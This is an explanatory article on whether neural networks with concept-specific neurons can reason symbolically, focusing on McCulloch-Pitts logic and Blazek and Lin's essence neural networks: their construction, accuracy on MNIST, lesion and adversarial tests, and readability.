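# Whether neural networks can reason symbolically through concept-specific neurons

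## What a concept-specific neuron is and what counts as symbolic reasoning

An artificial neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through many small units of arithmetic, called neurons after the nerve cells that inspired them. In most networks, people can't easily tell what a given neuron's output means. A concept-specific neuron is one whose output stands for a single nameable concept, such as "dog", or a distinction between concepts, such as "more like a 4 than like a 9".

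Symbolic reasoning means drawing conclusions by applying rules to discrete symbols according to their form. A program can conclude from "all ravens are black" and "Rex is a raven" that Rex is black, without storing anything else about birds. Such programs are easy to check, but *A neural network model of perception and reasoning* (Blazek and Lin, 2020) criticizes them because they often need manual tuning for each problem and cannot learn features from raw input. Neural networks can learn these features but are hard to check. A network whose neurons stood for concepts might learn features and still be easy to check. Whether it can depends on what such neurons compute, so their arithmetic comes first.

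### The artificial neuron

A neuron takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function:

output = σ(w·x + b)

Here w·x means w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn. Inputs with positive weights excite the neuron, and those with negative weights inhibit it. The constant b, the bias, sets how easily the neuron fires. For σ, Blazek and Lin use the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any total to a value between 0 (silent) and 1 (firing fully). The points x where w·x + b = 0 form a flat boundary, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. The output depends on which side of the boundary x lies and how far from it, so one neuron draws one distinction.

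A sigmoid neuron with two inputs, weights of 2 and 2, and a bias of −1 outputs σ(−1), about 0.27, for the input (0, 0) and σ(1), about 0.73, for (1, 0). Multiplying the weights and the bias by ten leaves the decision boundary where it was but changes the outputs to about 0.00005 and 0.99995, effectively no and yes. The extreme case is the threshold unit, which outputs 1 if w·x + b ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise.

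Networks arrange neurons in layers. The input layer holds the data (the brightness of each pixel, say) and the output layer gives the answer. The layers between them are called hidden because neither the data nor the desired answer fixes what their neurons should do. Engineers usually set the connection weights by gradient descent. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on these procedures at the University of Toronto, described computing the derivative of the network's overall error with respect to each weight, then changing that weight in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols, w becomes w − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η is a small step size. Training repeats this step many times over all the weights.

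This recipe only reduces error, so a hidden neuron may or may not end up standing for something nameable. It also needs a slope. A threshold unit's output is flat everywhere except at the jump, so a tiny change in a weight usually changes nothing, and the derivative doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weight. Plain gradient descent therefore cannot train the yes-or-no units that suit logic best.

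### Logic from threshold units

The link between neurons and logic predates the training methods. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) began by observing that a nerve cell either fires or does not, much as a statement is either true or false. They treated each neuron's firing as a proposition, roughly "what makes this neuron fire has just happened". Their idealized neuron fires one time step after enough of its excitatory inputs fire, unless an inhibitory input blocks it.

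They proved that for any network without loops, one can write a formula of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") that gives each neuron's firing in terms of the inputs. They also proved that one can build a network to compute any formula that is false when all its inputs are silent, using four building blocks: a delay, an OR, an AND, and an AND-NOT ("this and not that"). The restriction is needed because no neuron in their networks fires without input, so the networks cannot compute "neither A nor B". The bias used in modern networks removes this limit. For example, a threshold unit with weights of −1 and −1 and a bias of 0.5 fires only when both inputs are off.

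McCulloch and Pitts modeled how a cold object feels hot when it touches the skin for a moment but only cold when it touches for longer. They gave one neuron to each sensation. The heat neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The cold neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They wrote these conditions as a formula and built the network from its innermost bracket outward, adding a neuron for each intermediate clause, so the formula shows what every unit means.

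The standard small example is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A single threshold unit cannot compute it. The unit must stay off at (0, 0), so its threshold must be above zero. It must fire at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each weight alone must reach the threshold. But then the two weights together exceed the threshold, and the unit also fires at (1, 1), where it should stay off. *Learning Internal Representations*, a 1986 chapter, gives XOR as the classic problem that needs hidden units, because the input patterns that overlap least must produce the same output.

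Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR for binary inputs x1 and x2. The first unit, h1, fires if x1 + x2 ≥ 1, the second, h2, fires if x1 + x2 ≥ 2, and the output fires if h1 − h2 ≥ 1.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit h1 stands for "at least one input is on" and h2 for "both inputs are on". The output stands for "at least one, and not both". These are concept-specific neurons in miniature, and the network's calculation is also an argument that one can state in words. (Subtracting h2 is a gentler kind of inhibition than an outright veto, but McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks with either kind can compute the same things, give or take some delay.)

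Different hidden units can produce the same XOR table. Let g1 fire if x1 − x2 ≥ 1 and g2 fire if x2 − x1 ≥ 1, and let the output fire if either does. This network gives the correct answer in all four rows, but g1 now means "only x1" and g2 "only x2". McCulloch and Pitts noted that indefinitely many networks compute any given formula, and that nobody can infer the wiring from behaviour alone. A correct answer is therefore no evidence about which concepts, if any, a network's neurons stand for. Every threshold unit with two inputs has some simple description, but most possible units that take the 784 pixels of a small image as input have none.

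### One unit or many

A network can also represent a concept with a pattern of activity across many units. Researchers still use the definitions from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). A local (or localist) representation uses one unit for each entity, while a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units, each of which helps represent many entities.

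Their main argument for distributed patterns concerns generalization. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If each species has its own unit, only the chimpanzee unit's connections change, so the designer has to add another mechanism to extend the fact to gorillas. If chimpanzees and gorillas are similar patterns over the same units, the change partly applies to gorillas immediately. Distributed patterns also make new concepts easier to add. Giving a new concept its own unit requires a spare unit that already has the right connections, which will rarely exist. In a network of a million units, each randomly connected to ten thousand others, the chance that even one unit connects to a particular set of six others is one in a million.

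Local units have an advantage when a network must record which features belong together. A network could record a dot's position on a 100 by 100 grid with 100 units for the horizontal coordinate and 100 for the vertical. Two dots would then switch on two units in each group, and nothing in the activity would show which horizontal value belongs with which vertical one. Hinton and his co-authors call this the binding problem. Using one unit for every grid cell solves it, but requires 10,000 units instead of 200, and the number rises steeply with each further dimension.

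They presented distributed patterns as one way of implementing symbolic schemes, not as a rival to them. If that is right, symbolic reasoning does not require concept-specific neurons, and the case for having them rests more on being able to read, check and edit what the network does. The contrast between local and distributed representations is also not absolute. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe a distributed representation as a many-to-many relation between concepts and neurons, and add that each neuron must still represent something. A neuron for "closed loop at the top" is a local representation of the loop and part of a distributed representation of the digits 8 and 9. The choice between the two is still open, and *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (2025) proposes giving language models localist units, with free units assigned to new concepts as they arrive.

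Neuroscientists had the same argument about brains, over the "grandmother cell". Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term to a joke that Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969. In the joke, a surgeon removes the cells that encode a patient's mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost all associations with his own, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had meanwhile proposed "gnostic units" as a serious hypothesis. Barwich argues that nobody ever clearly defined the grandmother cell, leaving it uncertain whether it would respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, and to her face only or also to her voice and the smell of her house.

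Recordings from epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes later revealed something close. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) tracked 1,415 units in 17 patients. Of these, 339 responded to at least one picture, and 314 responded to exactly one of the pictures the patient saw. Of those 314, 86 also responded to the written name of what the picture showed, and neuroscientists call these concept cells. However, 659 of the 1,415 recordings were "multi-units", which combine the signals of several cells. The researchers also point out that a unit that didn't respond might have done so if they had shown the right thing. By the same reasoning, a unit that responded to only one picture might also respond to many things the patient wasn't shown.

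A concept-specific neuron probably responds to more than one concept. The famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also fired to a picture of her co-star Lisa Kudrow, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that cells in this region respond on average to 1–3% of the pictures in a session. If a cell responded to 1% of the 10,000 people and things a person might know, it would respond to a hundred of them. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe a small group of cells for each concept, with some overlap between groups. They show one cell that fired to the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, though all three appeared in the *Rocky* films. They also reject a recent proposal that such cells track shared visual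 features, partly because it relies on a single trial per picture. Quian Quiroga helped discover the cells and is hardly neutral, but the objection about trials is fair.

So the brain evidence favours sparse codes, in which few cells are active for any one concept, over a strict rule of one cell per concept. It also shows that a neuron's apparent meaning depends on what the experimenter thought to try, which is a concern when inspecting artificial networks too.

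The first guess about what a neuron responds to is wrong for many neurons in artificial networks. Some are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers checked for a subtle shared feature and found that the neuron detects whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets separately. A neuron that responds to varied images is not polysemantic if one concept covers them all, as "dog head" does for another InceptionV1 neuron that responds to dog heads facing either way. Polysemantic neurons make it hard to interpret weights in the way that worked for XOR, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

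### Four tests of symbolic reasoning

Papers on this topic use "symbolic" loosely. Blazek and Lin define symbolic manipulation as having neuron outputs of only 0 or 1, with 0.5 for ties and uncertainty. This definition covers the values a network uses but not how well it reasons with them, so threshold units with random weights would qualify. Four more demanding tests separate the abilities at issue.

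- Combining truth values: given which simple statements are true, the network gives the right value for a compound such as "A and not B", whatever the combination of inputs.
- Chaining steps: the result of one inference serves as a premise of the next, as when "Fido is a dog" leads to "Fido is a mammal" and that leads to "Fido has lungs". A network that had merely stored the last answer would give the same output, so passing requires evidence that the middle step does some work inside the network.
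- Generalizing a rule: the network applies what it learned to combinations or sizes absent from its training. A network trained on all four rows of the XOR table cannot show this, because no row is left over.
- Binding variables: the network attaches a particular item to a role for the moment, such as "Mary" to "the one who loves". With one unit each for Mary, John and loving, "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" produce identical activity. A rule such as "if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z" has to work for any three people.

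The 1943 theorems show that networks with hand-set weights can pass the test of combining truth values. They establish much less about the other tests. A layered network can compute nested formulas, but someone has to wire each formula in advance, and propositional logic has no variables that would let one rule apply to many people or objects. McCulloch and Pitts did remark that a network with a tape to read and write can compute whatever a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can. Some hand-wired network with such a tape could therefore, in principle, run any reasoning program. But this gives no reason to expect chaining, generalization or binding from a network that learned from examples. McCulloch and Pitts set learning aside, arguing that changes in the connections would not invalidate the logical description, and they offered no procedure for finding the weights.

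### Where concept-specific neurons come from

Researchers have since tried to obtain concept-specific neurons in three ways. The first is to build them directly. Blazek and Lin's essence neural network computes a boundary for each pair of subconcepts, so every neuron's function is known from the start. The second is to train hidden units with gradient descent to match concepts that people have labelled in the data. The third is to look for them in networks that nobody designed to be readable. Olah and colleagues report that InceptionV1, after ordinary training, contains small groups of neurons that implement AND, OR or XOR over visual features, the kind of logical operations that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943.

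A neurosymbolic system does not need reasoning neurons, because a network perceives and a separate logic program reasons, using the network's outputs as symbols. Blazek and Lin object that such hybrids do symbolic work only on a network's outputs and so do not explain how neurons could reason, which matters if the aim is to understand brains. An engineer may not mind, since a logic program already has chaining and variables. The remaining difficulty is ensuring that the network's symbols mean what the program's rules assume.

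## How essence neural networks build a neuron for each distinction

Building concept-specific neurons directly requires choosing which distinctions they should make. Blazek and Lin, then at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, based their choice on Aristotle's ideas. Their essence neural network (ENN) sorts the training examples into groups and then computes a separate neuron to tell one group from another. They posted the method as a preprint in 2020 and published it in *Nature Computational Science* in 2021.

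### Kinds and differences

In *How Aristotle is Fixing Deep Learning's Flaws*, a 2022 essay in The Gradient, Blazek explains how the approach draws on Aristotle. For Aristotle, a definition gives a thing's genus (the wider class it belongs to) and its differentia (the attribute that separates it from the rest of that class). If a human is defined as a rational animal, "animal" is the genus and "rational" is the differentia. Blazek thinks learning a concept should work the same way, with the learner grouping similar examples and then finding what separates each group from the others.

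Blazek also treats each neuron as a proposition, as McCulloch and Pitts did. An ENN has two types of proposition. A differentia neuron's output means "more like A than B", where A and B are two groups of examples. A concept neuron separates A from all the other classes, so its output means "like A" or "not like A".

To explain how a single neuron can draw such distinctions, Blazek and Lin rely on a theory from cognitive science that natural concepts occupy convex regions in a space of features. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A flat boundary can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap, and a single neuron can draw that boundary.

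Many classes are not convex, though. Blazek's example is the characters 1, n, 9, H, 3 and q. Nothing about their shapes makes three of them numbers, so a reader has to recognize each character before classing it as a number or a letter. The class "frog" has the same problem because it includes both tadpoles and adults. ENNs therefore split each class into subconcepts that are easier to separate.

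XOR shows why splitting concepts into subconcepts helps. No single line separates its true cases from its false ones, but a line can separate any one of the four inputs from any other. If each input is its own subconcept, the neurons for the true cases mean "only x1" and "only x2". The method therefore determines which of the possible XOR networks is built, which the correct outputs alone could not do.

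The resemblance to Aristotle is loose, because the differentia between two groups of images is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses rather than a named quality such as "rational". Philosophers have described reasoning in several ways, although Blazek told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that the neurons reason "in the exact same way that philosophers have always described our reasoning process". Blazek and Lin themselves cite Wittgenstein, who used the word "game" to argue that the things covered by one word may share no defining feature.

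### From clusters to concepts

The algorithm starts from labelled examples, such as images of handwritten digits marked 0 to 9. Within each class it looks for subconcepts without using any further labels. Every image begins as its own cluster. The algorithm then keeps merging clusters, each time choosing the pair whose merger adds least to the spread of images around their cluster's average. If the two clusters contain m and n images and their averages lie a distance d apart, merging them adds

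mn/(m + n) × d²

to the total squared distance. Merging stops at the same cutoff in every class, so a class with more varied examples tends to get more subconcepts. The engineer chooses the total number.

Next, the algorithm computes a boundary between each pair of subconcepts from different classes. (Blazek and Lin found no need to compare subconcepts of the same class, since mistaking one sort of 4 for another does no harm.) It uses a linear support-vector machine, or SVM. This is a standard method that finds the flat boundary with the widest empty strip between two groups. Give each example in group A the label y = 1 and each example in group B the label y = −1. The SVM then chooses w and b to

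minimize ½|w|² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example x.

The strip is 2/|w| wide, so the smallest w gives the widest strip. When the groups overlap, no boundary meets every condition, so the SVM allows violations, with a penalty that the engineer sets. Only the examples at the edge of the strip or inside it, called support vectors, determine the boundary.

Suppose two measurements describe each piece of produce, with apples clustered tightly around (3, 1) and carrots around (1, 3). An SVM fitted to just the two centres gives w = (0.5, −0.5) and b = 0. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 at the apple centre and −1 at the carrot centre. The strip's width is 2/0.707 = 2.83, the full distance between the centres. Adding an apple at (5, 0) would change nothing, because it lies outside the strip. Adding one at (2, 1) would move the boundary, because it falls inside the strip.

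These values of w and b become the weights and bias of a differentia neuron. Its output is σ(1) = 0.73 at the apple centre, 0.27 at the carrot centre and 0.5 anywhere on the boundary. Blazek and Lin multiply the weights and bias by a constant to make the output change more steeply across the boundary. A multiplier of 10 raises the output at the apple centre to σ(10) = 0.99995.

The original neuron also outputs 0.73 at (103, 101), which is far from both clusters. It only distinguishes apples from carrots and classifies even inputs that are neither, so recognizing an apple takes several comparisons.

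Sixty subconcepts spread evenly over ten digits form 1,620 pairs from different digits, each with its own differentia neuron, so the algorithm prunes these neurons. For each subconcept, it fits a trial SVM against all the other classes, using only the differentia neurons that involve that subconcept. It repeatedly drops the neurons with small weights and refits, stopping once the SVM's margin has narrowed too much or the errors have risen too far. It then removes any differentia neuron that no subconcept still uses. An ENN with 60 subconcepts for MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, ended up with 394 differentia neurons.

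The algorithm then computes the final subconcept neurons, again with SVMs, each of which separates one subconcept from the examples of every other class. Add onions to the example, clustered around (5, 1). The SVM for apples against onions gives w = (−1, 0) and b = 4, so this neuron favours apples when the first measurement is below 4. With sharp outputs, the two differentia neurons produce these values:

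| Produce | More apple than carrot | More apple than onion | Weighted sum for "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carrot | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Onion | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The last column uses the weights (2, 2) and bias −3 that an SVM finds when it separates the apple row from the other two. The sum is positive only when both comparisons favour apples, so the subconcept neuron computes an AND. It still can't reject strange inputs, because it only tests whether an input is more like an apple than like the alternatives in the training data. A reading of (−100, −200) resembles no produce in that data, but it passes both comparisons, so the apple neuron fires.

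The last step connects the subconcepts to the classes, here "fruit" and "vegetable". The algorithm can use one more round of SVMs or connect each subconcept directly to its own class. In a network for a route-finding task, Blazek and Lin started with connections of weight 10 and a bias of −5. With these values, a concept neuron acts as an OR gate, outputting σ(5), about 0.993, if one of its subconcepts fires and σ(−5), about 0.007, if none does. Earlier designs called Voronoi neural networks also fed flat boundaries into AND and OR gates, but they drew the boundaries around individual training points. An ENN uses clusters instead, which keeps it much smaller when there is a lot of data.

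### How much gradient descent remains

According to the preprint's appendix, Blazek and Lin set the weights of an ENN's last layer and then refined them by gradient descent so that the outputs would work better as probabilities. They used the same procedure to tune the multiplier for the subconcept neurons. VentureBeat, however, reported that ENNs use neither gradient descent nor backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each hidden weight contributes to the error. *Explainable neural networks that simulate reasoning* (Blazek and Lin, 2021) also calls the method "non-gradient-based".

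This exception is small, since the last layer of the MNIST network with 394 differentia neurons has 600 of the network's roughly 333,000 connections. The preprint's broader contrast between "concept construction" and "optimization" is more misleading, because fitting an SVM is itself an optimization problem. An ENN differs in having a separate objective for each neuron, defined on particular groups of examples, whereas ordinary training has one objective for the whole network.

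### Accuracy on small images

Blazek and Lin compared each ENN with a network of the same size that they trained by gradient descent. The table gives the preprint's results for three perception tasks: telling wide rectangles from tall ones, telling convex shapes from non-convex ones, and reading MNIST digits. All the images are 28 by 28 pixels.

| Task | Differentia neurons | Subconcept neurons | ENN error | Gradient-trained error | ENN training (minutes) | Gradient training (minutes) |
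|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 201 | 56 | 0.22% | 0.02% | 13.4 | 4.7 |
| Convex shapes | 311 | 80 | 6.93% | 7.06% | 46.3 | 17.4 |
| MNIST, no convolution | 394 | 60 | 2.73% | 1.62% | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 127 | 84 | 2.35% | 1.03% | 61.0 | 41.5 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 3,167 | 84 | 0.86% | 0.93% | 123.5 | 49.8 |

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position. To build the filters for an ENN, Blazek and Lin cut random patches from the training images and clustered them. For each cluster, they computed an SVM to separate its average from the others and used the SVM's weights as a filter. After each set of filters, the network kept only the strongest response in each 2 by 2 block. They built two such layers and put an ordinary ENN on top.

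Blazek and Lin describe the accuracy of the two methods as comparable, which is a bit generous. Without convolution, the ENN misclassified 273 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, while the other method misclassified 162. The largest ENN misclassified 86, compared with 93 for the other method, a difference that could easily be chance. The result is still respectable, since Blazek and Lin neither pruned this network nor searched for good settings.

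The comparison networks also fell short of the best gradient-trained networks, which had brought MNIST error down to about 0.2% by 2012. Blazek and Lin gave the comparison networks the ENN's layer sizes and tuned only the batch size and the length of training. The results therefore support only the modest conclusion that a network built from explicit distinctions can read digits well. They give no reason to choose an ENN for its accuracy on images or its training speed, since the ENN took longer to train in four of the five comparisons.

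### Sparse connections and lesions

Each subconcept neuron could receive input from every differentia neuron that survived pruning, but most of its weight was concentrated on a few of them. Blazek and Lin saw no such concentration in the gradient-trained networks. A given image produced a distributed pattern of activity across the ENN's differentia neurons, while only a few subconcept and concept neurons fired. An ENN therefore combines distributed and localist representation.

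Blazek and Lin also deleted second-layer neurons, which in the ENN are the subconcept neurons, one at a time and measured accuracy on each digit after every deletion. They removed neurons with similar activity consecutively, on the assumption that such neurons would sit close together in a brain. The ENN lost its ability to recognize the digits one digit at a time, while the gradient-trained network's accuracy fell haphazardly. They compare the ENN's losses to those in multiple sclerosis and vascular dementia, where local damage can remove particular functions in sequence.

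They believe this is the first artificial network in which sparsity and modularity arose without anyone designing them in. That may be fair for the sparsity of the connections, but it is hard to accept for modularity, because the algorithm makes each subconcept out of examples from one class. A network that loses all its subconcept neurons for 4 should therefore stop recognizing 4s. The lesion test confirms, as expected, that the neurons do the job they were built for.

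The test also counts against an analogy that Blazek uses in The Gradient. Blazek compares an ordinary network to a hospital where every doctor knows a little about many specialties, and argues that such a hospital would struggle when doctors go on vacation. But a hospital with only one neurologist has no neurology when that doctor is away, and roughly the same thing happened to the ENN.

### Noise and a simple attack

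An adversarial attack makes small changes to an input so that a network misclassifies it. Blazek and Lin used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the network's error:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here L is the error on the correct answer and ∇L is its slope with respect to each pixel. For the apple-and-carrot neuron, the attack moves the apple at (3, 1) to (3 − ε, 1 + ε). The weighted sum falls from 1 to 1 − ε, so the neuron's classification flips once ε passes 1. In general, a neuron's classification flips when ε exceeds |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 pixels that sum can be large, so changes too small to see can add up to a wrong answer.

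Blazek and Lin raised ε for each test image until the network failed. The ENNs withstood changes several times larger than the gradient-trained networks did, and images designed to fool a gradient-trained network did not fool the ENN. The gap was wider for a larger pair of MNIST networks, in which the ENN had 1,465 differentia neurons and 150 subconcept neurons. The attacks on the ENN were also easier to interpret visually, as they tended to darken the digit's strokes. ENNs were more robust to random noise too. When Blazek and Lin gradually blended one digit into another, both networks' answers changed at about the same distance, but when they blended a digit into random black and white pixels, the ENN's answer changed later.

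It isn't clear whether the ENN's results come from its concept-specific neurons or from wide margins. SVMs are designed to find wide margins, and Blazek and Lin attribute the even spacing of the ENN's boundaries to the SVMs. The preprint doesn't compare the ENN with a network that has equally wide margins but no assigned concepts, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The attack is also weak, because it takes a single step, whereas stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the slope each time. Steep sigmoids can make any method that relies on slopes unreliable, since a neuron with a weighted sum of 10 has a slope of only 0.000045. The attacks borrowed from the other network did not depend on the ENN's slopes, and they failed too, which somewhat reduces this worry. Still, the rival networks had no defensive training, such as training on adversarial images, so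 the evidence shows only an advantage over undefended networks against one simple attack.

### What one can read from a neuron

For every differentia neuron in an ENN without convolution, the designer knows which two groups of training images it separates, and doesn't have to guess from the neuron's responses, as neuroscientists do with brain cells. Displayed as an image, the neuron's weights are positive where one group tends to have bright pixels and negative where the other does. Blazek and Lin found little visible structure in the corresponding weights of the gradient-trained networks, so the ENN is easier to interpret in this respect.

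Knowing each neuron's purpose also makes a network easier to adjust after training. When an ENN's two highest output probabilities are within a factor of two of each other, Blazek and Lin let it shift the biases of all its subconcept neurons together. The biases go up if none of these neurons is firing above 0.5 and down otherwise, until one answer stands out. This often improved accuracy, especially with little training data. They compare it to slow, deliberate thought, though shifting a set of thresholds is a very limited form of deliberation. They also argue that the black-box nature of gradient-trained networks rules out anything similar, a claim that has dated badly now that language models trained by gradient descent work through problems at length before answering.

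The larger difficulty is that a group can lack a name even when its purpose is known. The clustering groups 4s whose pixels overlap, so one subconcept might contain slanted 4s, another might contain 4s in thick ink, and a third might match no category a person would recognize. Asking for 50 subconcepts instead of 60 would produce different groups. If a concept-specific neuron must stand for something nameable, a neuron that detects whether an image is more like one group of 4s than one group of 9s is a borderline case.

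Blazek's answer in The Gradient is that people can understand a discovered concept through its examples, its average, its borderline cases or the propositions that describe it. This works quite well for digits, where one can look at the average image. It would work less well for, say, a cluster of patients described by 500 blood measurements. Blazek also points out that labels can define some or all of the concepts in advance. That would solve the naming problem, but someone would have to supply the labels, as they do for a concept bottleneck model.

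Even with good names, some of the reasoning would look odd. The final subconcept neurons can use every surviving differentia neuron, including ones that compare two groups unrelated to the subconcept. The neuron for one kind of 7 might depend partly on whether the image looks more like a 4 than a 9. An engineer can see that connection and measure its weight, but few people would give it as a reason for calling something a 7. The weight is concentrated on a few comparisons, which limits this problem but does not remove it.

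The easiest MNIST network to read takes pixels as its input and has an error of 2.73%. The more accurate network that matched gradient descent is harder to read, because its 3,167 differentia neurons take as input the responses of filters made from clusters of image patches. Blazek and Lin display the filters of the smaller convolutional ENN and judge by eye that they seem more regular and interpretable than those from gradient descent. They did not test whether people who looked at the filters or neurons could explain or predict the network's answers, so the evidence that an ENN can be both accurate and readable is incomplete, even for digits.

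### Scale and use by others

These networks are much smaller than present vision models. The MNIST network without convolution has about a third of a million weights, while an image model that Google researchers trained in 2023 has 22 billion. The training data are also small: MNIST has 60,000 grey training images in ten classes, while ImageNet, a long-standing test of object recognition, has about 1.3 million colour training photographs in 1,000 classes.

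The algorithm would be hard to scale because it computes a boundary for each pair of subconcepts, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of subconcepts. With six subconcepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, there would be almost 18 million pairs. Pruning would not reduce this computation because it begins only after the algorithm has computed the boundaries. One remedy, based on Aristotle's scheme, would be to sort an input into a broad genus first and compare it only with other members of that genus. Blazek and Lin say their approach allows several rounds of division and list deeper networks among the possible improvements, but they mostly tested the simple design with one round.

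Other researchers have discussed ENNs more than they have tested them. *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2022) credits them with partly overcoming the unpredictability of gradient-based training, in a passage that largely repeats Blazek and Lin's account. Bakarji's commentary *Distilling data into code* (2024) welcomes deep distilling, a follow-up method from Lin's laboratory that turns a trained ENN into computer code. No group outside the laboratory appears to have published a replication or a large-scale ENN by late 2026.

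When the journal version came out, Blazek told VentureBeat that practical commercial applications could follow within a few years. UT Southwestern's *UTSW team’s new AI method may lead to ‘automated scientists’* (2024) reports new results on small rule-learning problems, but still says only that deep distilling could "eventually" be used on large scientific datasets.

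## Logic, rules and readable code from on-off neurons

An ENN that sorts produce or reads digits works with degrees of resemblance, such as 0.73 for "more like an apple than a carrot". Rules usually need a yes or no, which Blazek and Lin get by making the multiplier on each neuron's weights and bias very large.

With a multiplier of 1,000, a weighted sum of 0.05 gives an output of σ(50), which is effectively 1, and a sum of −0.05 gives effectively 0. A sum of exactly zero gives 0.5 whatever the multiplier. Every neuron therefore outputs 1 for yes, 0 for no or 0.5 for a tie. Ties are rare when the inputs are measured distances but common when they are whole numbers, such as counts of white pixels.

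When neurons are either on or off, one can try to read the network as a logic circuit. Plain gradient descent cannot train such neurons, though other researchers have found ways around this. An ENN avoids the problem because an SVM finds each boundary first and the multiplier only sharpens it.

Blazek and Lin compared these symbolic ENNs with gradient-trained networks of the same size on four problems. In the table's last two rows, the error is how much longer the network's route was, or how much deeper its decision tree was, than the one a standard greedy algorithm found.

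| Problem | Training examples | Differentia neurons | Subconcept neurons | ENN error | Gradient-trained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean functions | 64 | 4 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Orientation: short lines | 56 | 784 | 56 | 0% | 7.3% |
| Orientation: diagonals | same 56 | same | same | 0% | 31.7% |
| Orientation: box outlines | same 56 | same | same | 0% | 32.8% |
| Travelling salesman | 90 | 405 | 90 | 0.00 units | 2.04 units |
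| Decision trees | 20 | 180 | 20 | −0.001 nodes | 0.794 nodes |

### Every function of two inputs

There are 16 functions that turn two true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output, including AND, OR and XOR, because each of the four input combinations can lead to either answer. Blazek and Lin trained one ENN on all 16 together, using four examples per function, or 64 in total. Each example was a list of 18 numbers. The first two gave the inputs (1 for true, −1 for false), and the other 16 were flags, with only the requested function's flag switched on.

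Eight hidden neurons can handle 16 functions because a flag works as an adjustable threshold. If a neuron gives both inputs a weight of 1, the inputs add up to 2 when both are true, 0 when one is, and −2 when neither is. An AND flag that contributes −1 would make the neuron fire only when both inputs are true, while an OR flag that contributes 1 would make it fire when at least one is. Blazek and Lin drew their trained ENN as a circuit with four pairs of switches, where each pair flips when a particular inequality holds.

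The gradient-trained network also got all 64 examples right. The experiment couldn't test whether either network generalizes, because the training covered every row of every truth table. It does show that the ENN method can find, from examples, the kind of circuit that McCulloch and Pitts had to wire by hand. The ENN also handled inputs partway between true and false better. Its answers tended to follow the nearest clear-cut case, as expected when boundaries run midway between groups, while the other network's answers were erratic.

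### Wide or tall

The orientation problem tests generalization. The training set contained every possible image of a single white stripe, one pixel thick, running all the way across a black 28 by 28 pixel square, either horizontally (28 images) or vertically (28 images). The test images contained shorter lines, diagonal lines and the outlines of boxes, and the correct answer was "horizontal" if the shape was wider than it was tall.

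Each stripe became its own subconcept, so there were 28 × 28 = 784 pairs to separate. The SVM for a row and a column has equal positive weights for the row's pixels and equal negative weights for the column's. Its weight is zero for the pixel where they cross, which is white in both stripes. The resulting neuron fires if the row contains more white than the column. Each pixel is where one row and one column cross, so there is one such neuron per pixel.

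Blazek and Lin translated the trained network into pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). The printed version has some index slips, but it has three steps:

1. For every pixel, check whether its row or its column has more white.
2. For every row, use these comparisons to decide whether the row counts as present. Do the same for every column.
3. Answer "horizontal" if more rows than columns are present, and "vertical" otherwise.

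A 5 by 5 image makes the middle step easier to follow. Its only white pixels are three side by side in the centre of the middle row. That row beats all five columns, since it has three white pixels and no column has more than one. Each of the other four rows is empty, so it loses to three columns and ties with two. If a row's score is its wins minus its losses, the middle row scores 5 and every other row scores −3.

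For an image n pixels wide, the SVM for a row's subconcept neuron weights that row's score by 1 and every other row's score by −(n − 1). The neuron fires if the total exceeds n(n − 1), which is 20 for n = 5. The middle row's total is 5 − 4 × (−12) = 53, so its neuron fires. Any other row's total is −3 − 4 × (5 − 9) = 13, which is too low. The corresponding totals for the columns are negative. One row and no columns are present, so the network correctly answers "horizontal".

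Most of the middle row's 53 points come from the other rows' losses, which is why the rule carries over to new shapes. A wide shape, whether a stripe, a diagonal or a box, touches more columns than rows. It therefore leaves more rows than columns empty, and an empty row loses to every column containing any white.

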